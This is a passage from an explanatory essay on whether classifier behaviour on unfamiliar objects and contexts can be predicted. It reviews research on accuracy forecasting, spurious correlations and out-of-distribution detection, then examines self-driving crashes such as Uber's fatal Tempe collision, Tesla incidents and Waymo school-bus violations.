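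This is evidence against reading premise 4 to mean that the data must contain as many different objects as possible. It is weaker evidence about contexts, because the test used new objects, not familiar objects in new settings. Ramirez and colleagues say that the roles of object variety and background variety are still undetermined. They also haven't shown that the uneven mixture is what helps infants, which would take experiments that change what infants see.

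### How much coverage the evidence demands

Premise 4 is false if it means that the training data must contain every pairing of object and context. Networks have labelled more than 90% of unseen pairings correctly, at least in simple images. In theory, a network with a linearly factored representation would need to see only a tiny share of the pairings, and large pretrained models already have part of that structure.

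The premise is true in a weaker form. The data must break the link between object and context often enough that a network gains more from learning the object than from memorising the exceptions. No single percentage applies to every case. The figure of 75% comes from simple images and networks that started from random weights, and the figure of about a third comes from artificial scenes. Both would probably be too high for a pretrained network that only has to ignore the background. It matters more that each object appears in several contexts, that each context appears with several objects, and that these overlaps connect the whole collection. A developer can check whether the variety is sufficient by testing on pairings left out of training, as Madan and colleagues did, because a network trained on less varied data may score higher on an ordinary test set.

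Marcus's complaint that "there's always something new" is partly about contexts that are missing from the training data. In nearly all these experiments, every test context had appeared in training with some other object. A network trained on pictures of dogs on snow and cows elsewhere may be able to recognise a cow on snow. If the data contains no snow at all, there is no list for snow to add to the cow's, and neither the proofs nor the background swaps apply. The developers then have to collect some pictures of snow, but they don't need one for every animal.

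## Predicting how a classifier will label an object it has not seen

Premise 5 is that nobody can foresee how a classifier will behave towards unseen objects, and its first half concerns the label. A trained classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, so anyone who has the picture can predict the label by running the classifier. Developers usually want to predict something harder. They may want to estimate what share of thousands of new, unlabelled pictures the classifier gets right, or whether its label for one particular picture is correct. Before they have any pictures, they may also want to know which mistakes it will make, such as calling a cow on a beach a camel.

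### Average accuracy on a new kind of picture

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on held-out pictures from each model's training dataset and on pictures from a different source, to test whether the first predicts the second. For many pairs of datasets, the two accuracies lay almost exactly on a line when plotted against each other.

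The line is straight only on a probit scale, which spreads out percentages near 0 and 100. The probit function Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 80% into 0.84 and 95% into 1.64. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new pictures) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar pictures) + *b*

where *a* and *b* are the same for every model but differ between datasets. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured *a* = 0.834 and *b* = −0.228. A model that gets 95% of ordinary photographs right should therefore get about 87% of the foggy ones right, and a model that gets 80% should get about 68%.

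Miller and colleagues found that the line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models on a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected in much the same way as the first. On satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. The fit was looser on images from new wildlife cameras, where models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line, which explained 88% of the variation, and models trained from scratch followed another, which explained 54%.

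Nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines lay on the same lines as deep networks. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training pictures moved it along the line but not off it. By this measure, classifiers that store examples are as predictable as deep networks.

### Forecasting without labels

To find *a* and *b*, a developer needs labels for some of the new pictures. Baek and colleagues found a way to do without them by measuring how often two networks give the same label to the same picture. Their simplest method has three steps:

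1. Take several networks trained on the same data and measure how often each pair agrees on familiar pictures and on the new ones.
2. Fit a line through these agreement rates on the probit scale.
3. Use its *a* and *b* to turn each network's accuracy on familiar pictures into an estimate for the new ones.

This works because, for neural networks, the agreement line nearly coincides with the accuracy line. For the foggy photographs, the agreement line had *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239. It predicts 88% and 69% for the two models above, while the accuracy line gives 87% and 68%. A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement rates, missed the true accuracy by about two points or less on seven of eight datasets where the line held, and by 3.9 points on the other. Baek and colleagues don't know why the two lines coincide. The lines don't coincide for nearest-neighbour classifiers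 or other older methods, so the agreement forecast doesn't work for a program that looks up stored cases.

Agreement can also be high for a bad reason. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) compared four vision-language models, each in two modes, on eye charts whose symbols point in different directions. The rate at which each combination of model and mode matched the majority answer correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (*r* = 0.998). One model matched the majority on 97.2% of symbols and was correct on 97.0%, and another matched it on 44.2% and was correct on 43.0%. But the models shared a tendency to answer "right", and on one chart every symbol pointed right, so agreement and accuracy would match there even if the models weren't reading the symbols.

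Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, ran the broadest comparison of such forecasts, testing ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most did well on artificial damage such as blur and noise, which earlier studies had mostly used, but they generally failed on natural changes such as new cameras and new backgrounds. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the weakness to methods that rely only on the model under test, whose predictions become biased when the data changes. It proposes also using a second, more robust model.

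### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues had already found an exception in slides of breast tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the hospitals in their training data ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On the same data, Baek and colleagues' refined estimates were off by 5.5 percentage points on average. The agreement rates don't form a line in such cases either, which gives developers a warning.

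A spurious correlation can also break the line, which is harder to notice. Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line often appears because the test data leaves the spurious correlation intact, so a model that relies on it does well on both old and new pictures. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen thinks researchers tend to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

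Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing test sets for groups of new pictures on which models with higher accuracy on familiar pictures did worse. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, recorded which new pictures each one got right, and used an optimisation procedure to look for such a group. They checked the result on models they had not used in the search.

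On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, the correlation between classifiers' accuracy on familiar cameras and their accuracy on a new camera was 0.89 over all the new camera's pictures, but −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 of them, about 16%. The subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs. The other pictures looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the test data but −0.60 on a subset containing more than 70% of it.

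Choosing pictures at random kept the correlation positive, and choosing the pictures that most models got wrong brought it close to zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the reversal. Finding these subsets requires labels and thousands of trained models, which a developer with a new kind of picture doesn't have. The size of the subset also varies a lot. On a dataset of drawings and paintings, it was at most 8% of the pictures, and the correlation on it was only −0.33.

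Memorising can also help to break the link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Amartya Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was weakly correlated with the label, and gave some of the pictures wrong labels. Models that were better on familiar data were also better on new data when few labels were wrong, but worse when many were. The same happened on satellite images, but the correlation stayed positive when training stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels. As in Bayat and colleagues' theorem, the damage came from memorising combined with a spurious feature.

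### Confidence as a warning

The simplest warning sign that a classifier may mislabel a picture is low confidence, where confidence is the largest percentage that softmax assigns to any label. A developer can set a threshold and send every picture below it to a person. A threshold can also give an estimate of average accuracy on new pictures. If a classifier gets 80% of the held-out pictures right, the developer chooses a threshold that 80% of those pictures exceed. If 60% of the new pictures exceed it, the estimated accuracy on them is 60%.

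In Baek and colleagues' tests, this method missed by 1.8 points on the foggy photographs and 11.9 points on the tissue slides, while agreement missed by 1.5 and 5.5. It also did worse for weaker models. If a classifier is sure of its mistakes, its confidence will exceed the threshold on pictures it gets wrong.

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves that confidence can fail completely for unknown classes. Take the earlier case of a bicycle in front of a classifier with only the labels "cow" and "camel". The bicycle's own features favour neither label, so they cancel out and only the background counts. If cows and camels were equally common in training, the confidence in "cow" is

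*c* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β*s*))

where *s* is the strength of the background's signal for "cow" and 2β is the weight that the classifier gives it. A background signal of 2β*s* = 4.6 makes the classifier 99% confident that the bicycle is a cow, and 6.9 makes it 99.9% confident. For any confidence between 0% and 100%, some background produces it. The proof uses an idealised model in which each feature follows a bell curve. It shows that such pictures exist, but not how often a camera would take one.

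### Distance to the training data

Another way to judge a new picture is to measure its distance from the training pictures, usually in a network's representation instead of in pixels. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses this approach to define corner cases, the rare and difficult situations that automated cars have to handle.

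Engineers had usually sorted corner cases by example. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) extended a list that groups examples into levels, and linked each level to ways of detecting it. The levels run from faulty pixels through bad weather and unknown objects to whole traffic scenarios. Schmidt and colleagues object that such lists don't account for what a system has trained on. One list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some cars on the market drive themselves only in traffic jams.

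One definition of a corner case is a picture *x* with label *y* for which P(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. A corner case is semantic if its label is missing from the training data, as with an unknown animal. It is covariate if the label is there but the picture as a whole looks unlike the training pictures, as in snow. Adding snowy pictures to the training data stops snow from being a corner case. A known object in an unusual place may or may not be a corner case, depending on whether the model's answer changes with location.

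To find covariate cases, Schmidt and colleagues use a network trained on the Cityscapes dataset to label every pixel of a street scene. They average its representation of each training picture into one list of numbers and store the lists. A new picture's score is the squared distance from its list to the 50th-nearest stored list. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.

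This method reached 99.8% on roads in India, 99.9% on a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night driving, and 98.9% on artificial rain, but only 85.1% on artificial fog. Fog turned out to be hard to detect mainly where it did little harm. A similar method, which fits bell curves to the stored lists, gave these results for three densities of fog:

| Fog | Detection (AUROC) | Overlap between the network's regions and the true ones |
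|---|---|---|
| Light | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| Medium | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| Dense | 98.5% | 68.5% |

The networks' own uncertainty was a much worse guide. Schmidt and colleagues averaged it over all the pixels of each picture, and in seven of ten comparisons the result was below 50%. One network was usually less uncertain about Indian roads than about the roads it had trained on. The researchers explain that these estimates suit small unknown objects, not changes that affect the whole picture.

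Distance works for this task because rain and foreign roads change most of the picture. It is less good at finding pictures that look ordinary but break a spurious correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues tried selecting the new pictures furthest from the training data in CLIP's representation. Models' accuracy on these pictures usually remained positively correlated with their accuracy on familiar ones. The method missed the reversals that their own search had found because it does not measure which features the models associate with which labels.

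### Distance between object and background

Bersch and colleagues measured a different distance, between an object and the kind of object that belongs in its background. The fall in accuracy with distance described earlier remained in all 35 models after they controlled for the object's size and position and for differences between individual backgrounds and objects. They got similar curves when they used distances from networks trained without ImageNet labels.

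A gradual fall in accuracy helps forecast averages but is little help in predicting the label of a single picture. If accuracy fell from 65% to 50% over the whole range, a forecaster who knew the distance would still be wrong about at least a third of the closest pairings and half of the most distant ones.

A person who saw the classifier's five highest-scoring labels could correct most of the errors in which many patches of the picture supported the right label. In those errors, the right label was among the five 98.7% of the time and was typically second. When few patches supported the right label, it was among the five only 37% of the time.

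*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) shows that distance from the training examples doesn't always lead to failure. The task was to infer the direction from which a camera views two objects. Ding rendered scenes in which the objects stayed at the same pixels while the camera moved around them, then fitted simple readouts to the representations of eight pretrained models. For comparison, Ding trained a small network on measurements from the pictures, such as the objects' apparent size and the shape of their shadows.

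Near the camera positions in the training scenes, the network that used measurements and the readouts from pretrained models were both accurate. Further away, the network's average error rose to 63 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. The readouts from seven of the eight pretrained models stayed within 6 to 8 degrees, and the eighth was off by 22. The camera positions were new only to the readouts, since the pretrained models may have seen many similar views, and the task didn't involve naming objects. The readouts' accuracy also didn't carry over for shapes whose appearance depends on the camera's height. Even so, two methods that were equally good near their examples differed greatly in accuracy far from them, so a forecast has to consider the features a method uses as well as the distance from its examples.

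### Tracing a prediction back to its examples

If classifiers depend on remembered pictures, it should help to know which ones produced a given answer. Feldman and Zhang measured this by training thousands of networks with and without particular pictures. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate the same effect from one trained network. Leaving out training picture *i* changes the loss on a new picture by about

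(1/*n*) × *g*_newᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of training pictures. The lists *g*_new and *g*ᵢ record how the loss on each of the two pictures responds to a small change in every weight, and the matrix *H* records how the average training loss curves as the weights change. A positive result means that the training picture helped.

The formula assumes that training has settled at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is seldom true of deep networks. Salaudeen and colleagues chose not to use influence functions, partly because earlier studies had found them fragile. They also point out that the method ranks training pictures and doesn't identify the new pictures a classifier will get wrong. Tracing a label back to training pictures is more useful for explaining it afterwards. If the pictures that contributed most to a "cow" label all show a pasture but the cows' poses differ widely,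 a developer has reason to suspect that the classifier relied on the pasture.

### Weaknesses that classifiers share

Developers can also look for mistakes that other classifiers make. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, split 40 ImageNet classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%, into two balanced halves. Li cut out eight kinds of animal and vehicle and pasted them onto eight kinds of background, making 100 pictures of each of the 64 combinations. Li then used the first half of the classifiers to find the hardest of the 40,320 possible ways to give each kind of object a different background.

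Li then tested the second half on new photographs. To avoid mistaking the effects of pasting for those of the background, he counted only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy hardly changed when he pasted objects back onto their own surroundings. Their average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest pairing. All 14 lost accuracy, and those weakest on ImageNet lost the most. When Li repeated the division into halves 200 times, the loss ranged from 5.8 to 7.6 points.

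Two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, account for about 4.6 of the 6.6 points. Without those objects and backgrounds, the drop for the hardest remaining pairing was about 3 points, too small to meet Li's test for a weakness that transfers. Rarity doesn't explain why both combinations are hard. In the collection the objects came from, buildings appear in 37% of pictures with aeroplanes, whereas the sea appears in 2% of pictures with trucks.

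Li also matched individual objects with individual backgrounds, which lowered accuracy on new photographs by 3.7 points less than matching kinds of object with kinds of background did. So the shared weaknesses involve general links between objects and backgrounds, and a developer can find them by testing other classifiers. However, the 40 classifiers may share training data, and all the test pictures were composites.

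The other classes that share an object's background also give some idea of which wrong label to expect. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) separates backgrounds that go with one other class from backgrounds that go with several. Open sea goes mostly with ships, so a network that misses the object is likely to label the picture "ship". The wrong label is harder to predict when the background goes with several classes, but combining the predictions of several networks helps on such pictures. Models can also get the right label from the background alone. When Bersch and colleagues removed the object, six typical models still gave its label 13.3% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels.

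### What remains hard to foresee

The first half of premise 5 is therefore too strong for known classes. If failures become more common with distance from the remembered pictures, and different classifiers share them, then even a classifier that compares new pictures with remembered ones is partly predictable. A developer can often estimate its average accuracy to within a few percentage points, find in advance many of the combinations of object and context it will handle badly, and sometimes predict which wrong label it will give. Predictions for single pictures are much less reliable.

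Prediction is harder for objects from unknown classes because every label the classifier can give them is wrong. An accuracy line doesn't apply, and networks that agree on a label are all wrong. Bersch and colleagues' distance can't be calculated, because it needs the classifier's weights for the object's class and an unknown class has none. Some systems flag unknown objects, but they make many mistakes. On street scenes with small obstacles, the better of Schmidt and colleagues' two networks wrongly flagged about 17% of the other pixels when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

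Confident errors on known classes are also hard to detect because several warning signs can fail together. When the earlier exemplar model put most of its weight on the background, it confidently labelled the cow on sand a camel. The image was close to a stored example, and other models with the same weights would have given the same label. To discover the error, someone would have to test the model on correctly labelled images of cows on sand.

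## Predicting what an unrecognised object will do next

The second half of premise 5 concerns how a machine uses a label. A self-driving car uses an object's label to help predict where the object will be a few seconds later, and it steers and brakes accordingly. If the label is wrong, the prediction may be wrong too. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documented such a case in its report on a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

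### From detection to braking

The car in Tempe belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was testing its own driving software on a modified Volvo. The software worked in five steps that many driving systems share:

1. **Detect.** Eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser pulses, scanned the surroundings for objects.
2. **Classify.** The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
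3. **Track.** It linked successive sightings of the same object, which gave the object's heading and speed.
4. **Forecast.** It generated several possible paths from the object's tracking history and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along that lane.
5. **Plan.** If a forecast path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

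In simplified form, the forecast is

P(path) = Σ P(goal | class, place) × P(path | goal, history)

where the sum runs over the goals that the design allows for that class. A wrong label brings in the wrong goals. If the object's real goal isn't among them, it has a probability of zero, however the object moves. A label that keeps changing does further damage if the software discards the object's history each time, as Uber's did.

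### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane, with a human operator on board. A woman was walking across the road from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. The car's records show how the software labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
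| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

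Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the woman's earlier positions, so it usually forecast that she would stay where she was. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and always treated them as standing still. When she kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up a new history of positions, the software assumed, as it usually did for those labels, that she would move with the traffic. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of its forecasts had her crossing in front of the car.

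The car could have stopped in time. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but had to build up to that at no more than 5 m/s³. From 44.6 mph, a stop within those limits takes about 42 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that she would move along the next lane.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The software then delayed braking for one second as a precaution against false alarms. By then, it could not have prevented the collision by braking within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died.

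The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Failures of recognition and faults of design

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. It failed to recognise a known class in an unfamiliar context. The NTSB attributes this failure to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a design that did not account for jaywalkers, but it doesn't explain how the location affected the label.

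Several other faults came from engineers' choices. They had the software discard an object's history when its label changed. They also had it assign no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, so even with the right label it might not have made the right forecast at once. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block only from her observed speed, and only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian. Engineers also chose the one-second delay and ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe. During tests they switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's.

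Uber later changed most of this. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian was jaywalking, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. But it also labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, so the simulation can't show whether a better forecast would have prevented the crash without the right label. Volvo simulated its own system on 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

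Contrary to premise 5, such behaviour can be partly foreseen. The exact sequence of labels would have been hard to predict, but an engineer who knew the rules could have worked out that an object whose label kept changing would seem to stand still. The situation wasn't new either. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving.

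### The overturned trailer

The overturned trailer that Koopman discussed lay on a freeway near Fontana, California, in the early hours of 5 May 2021. According to ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021), the truck had overturned five minutes before a Tesla hit it. The Tesla's driver died, and the truck driver and a motorist who had stopped to help suffered major injuries.

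The cause is much less clear. InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later* describes how the California Highway Patrol announced that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had been on, then withdrew the statement a day later. NBC DFW reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, had opened a special investigation. The Wall Street Journal later obtained video and partial data from the crash and reported that Autopilot had been on. Tesla replied that the car had warned the driver 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had begun to brake before the impact.

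Koopman introduced his explanation as "the kind of things that tend to go wrong" with such systems. It is an expert's opinion about a type of failure and is not based on the car's internal records. If Tesla is right about the braking, some system in the car had detected the truck, but too late. A late detection, a wrong label and a bad forecast would all look the same in a video.

The Journal got better data from an anonymous hacker on a similar crash near Los Angeles in 2021. One of the car's cameras detected a crashed pickup truck on the road and another did not. The car failed to recognise the truck as it got closer, and hit it at full speed. This suggests a problem in combining the cameras' views, which happens before the system chooses a label. An ordinary object could cause the same problem.

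NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. NHTSA blamed a combination of inattentive drivers and situations beyond the system's ability to detect obstacles or plan a path. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA doesn't separate objects that the system failed to detect from those it detected but handled badly. Its examples include emergency vehicles and a tractor-trailer turning across the road, both familiar kinds of object.

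### The parked jet

Marcus counts a Tesla's collision with a parked jet among the edge cases, unusual situations that he says confuse machine learning. The collision was filmed in 2022 at Felts Field, an airport near Spokane, Washington. According to AVweb's *Summoned Tesla Hits VisionJet*, the car hit the jet's tail with nobody at the wheel. According to a Reddit post, its owner had called it with Summon, a feature that brings the car to a person's phone. One press report in the AI Incident Database says the car kept pushing until it had turned the jet through half a circle. Another says neither Tesla nor the jet's maker had commented.

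Notebookcheck's *Video shows summoned Tesla Model Y crashing into Cirrus Vision jet* blames an overconfident owner who ignored Tesla's instructions. Marcus's reading is plausible, since few training pictures can have shown a jet in a car park. But the car didn't need to recognise the jet as an aeroplane to stop, and it kept pushing after contact, which suggests that it hadn't registered a solid object there at all.

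### Registering an obstacle without naming it

The usual reply to the critics is that a car can follow Marcus's rule against running into big things if it knows where the solid things are, even if it can't identify them. Lidar times the echo of a laser pulse, and the distance is the speed of light multiplied by half that time. An echo after 0.67 millionths of a second comes from something 100 metres away. The calculation uses no training pictures. Radar does the same with radio waves.

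An occupancy map combines many such measurements. It divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that each cell is filled. If a cell starts at 50% and one echo would raise it to 70%, each independent echo multiplies the odds by 70/30, so three echoes raise the probability to about 93%. A car with only cameras has to estimate the map with a trained network, so unfamiliar shapes may cause errors in the map too.

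The same approach works for forecasts. The simplest one based on motion is

future position = current position + velocity × time

and it needs no class. From the road's dimensions in the NTSB's report, the woman in Tempe walked roughly 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, or a little over 5 feet per second. If she kept a steady pace, a system that had tracked her for the first second and a half could have forecast that she would be in the car's lane when it arrived. It would have made no difference whether the label was "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other".

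Detecting an obstacle without identifying it isn't enough to avoid a collision. Uber's car, which had lidar, registered the woman as an unknown object more than five seconds before it hit her. It failed because its software treated unknown objects as stationary.

Braking for every unnamed object also has drawbacks. Uber added its one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking contributed to any of these.

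### Scores on rare road objects

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured how well detectors find unusual objects on real roads. Its 1,500 street scenes from Germany, Singapore and China contain 5,937 objects that blocked or were about to block the car's way. The objects fall into 34 classes, including dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones, and more than 90% belong to classes that driving datasets usually leave out.

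The researchers tested detectors trained on three large driving datasets. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the object enough, even if the label was wrong. They scored each detector by average recall, which is the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter overlap requirements. The best detector scored 12.8% on the unusual objects, compared with 40.4% on the objects in its own dataset. When the overlap only had to be half the combined area of the predicted and true boxes, that detector found 23.2% of the unusual objects.

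These figures probably understate how well detectors performed. For 1,057 of the scenes, the researchers had used another detector to remove the common objects it could find, so the common objects that remained were ones it had missed.

Ignoring the class did not help by itself. The team also tested the part of two detectors that proposes where an object might be before classifying it. These parts found between 7.4% and 10.6% of the unusual objects, no more than the best complete detectors did. They learn from labelled examples of common objects, so they can miss a pushchair even though they don't have to classify it.

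Lidar did better. The researchers' own method removes the echoes from the ground and groups the rest into objects. It compares neighbouring laser beams using the angle

θ = arctan[ *d*₂ sin α / (*d*₁ − *d*₂ cos α) ]

where *d*₁ is the longer distance, *d*₂ the shorter one and α the angle between the beams. If θ is large, the two points probably lie on the same surface. For beams 0.2 degrees apart, distances of 20 and 19.98 metres give about 74 degrees, while distances of 20 and 15 metres give 0.6 degrees, so the method would put the second pair in different objects.

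The method found 44.9% of large objects and 23.8% of medium-sized ones in the 309 German scenes, which the researchers had chosen by hand without using it. A standard camera detector found 8.3% and 6.7%. With a looser overlap requirement, the method found 63.9% of the large objects. This figure matters more for braking, because a car can brake without an exact outline of the obstacle, but it still means the method missed more than a third of the large objects.

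The method also relied on classes. It used a trained network to discard anything that looked like a building, a wall or vegetation, since a car would otherwise react to every hedge. If the network mistook an unusual object for background, it would discard that too.

CODA's scores are four years old and are weak evidence about current systems, though the newer networks that Schmidt and colleagues tested also had trouble with small obstacles. Tech Brew reported in February 2026 that Ed Olson, the head of the self-driving company May Mobility, thinks general-purpose vision algorithms do "a pretty good job" with strange objects, such as a disco ball carried by a pedestrian. Olson has a commercial interest in this claim and gave no figures.

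### What motion leaves out

If a car forecasts from motion alone, it will predict that an object at rest will stay at rest. This is right for a traffic cone but risky for a child standing at the kerb. A child who starts walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds, enough to be in the lane. In that time, a car at 45 mph travels about 40 metres, roughly the distance that Uber's software needed to stop. A car that waited for the child to move would react too late. It could instead slow down for everything that might move, but if it cannot classify objects, it would have to slow down for cones too.

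So a general obstacle detector with a motion forecast handles much of Koopman's example, since an overturned trailer is large, solid and stationary. It helps less with another of Marcus's examples, a street parade, where he worried that a car's "files for individual people" might not fit the crowd. The detector would keep the car from driving into the marchers, but it wouldn't determine that the car should stop and wait until they had passed. Olson similarly says that situations involving human behaviour are harder than strange objects because they require reasoning.

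US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the cars could slow down or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had recalled the software in December 2025, but most of the incidents happened after the company said it had updated every affected car. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, and its recall filing reported no collisions.

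NHTSA has not yet determined the cause. The cars slowed or stopped first, which suggests that they had detected the bus. An obstacle detector can't prevent this kind of error, because a car can pass a bus without touching it. The car has to recognise that this is a school bus with its signals still on, and predict that children may appear from behind it. School buses aren't rare, and Tech Brew notes that many robotaxi mishaps don't count as edge cases because the situations are relatively common.

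Robotaxis' overall safety record is far better than these incidents suggest. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries, than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers only the cities where Waymo operated. It is good evidence that a car can drive safely overall without a label for everything it meets, but it doesn't show how often the cars met an object they couldn't name or what they did when that happened.
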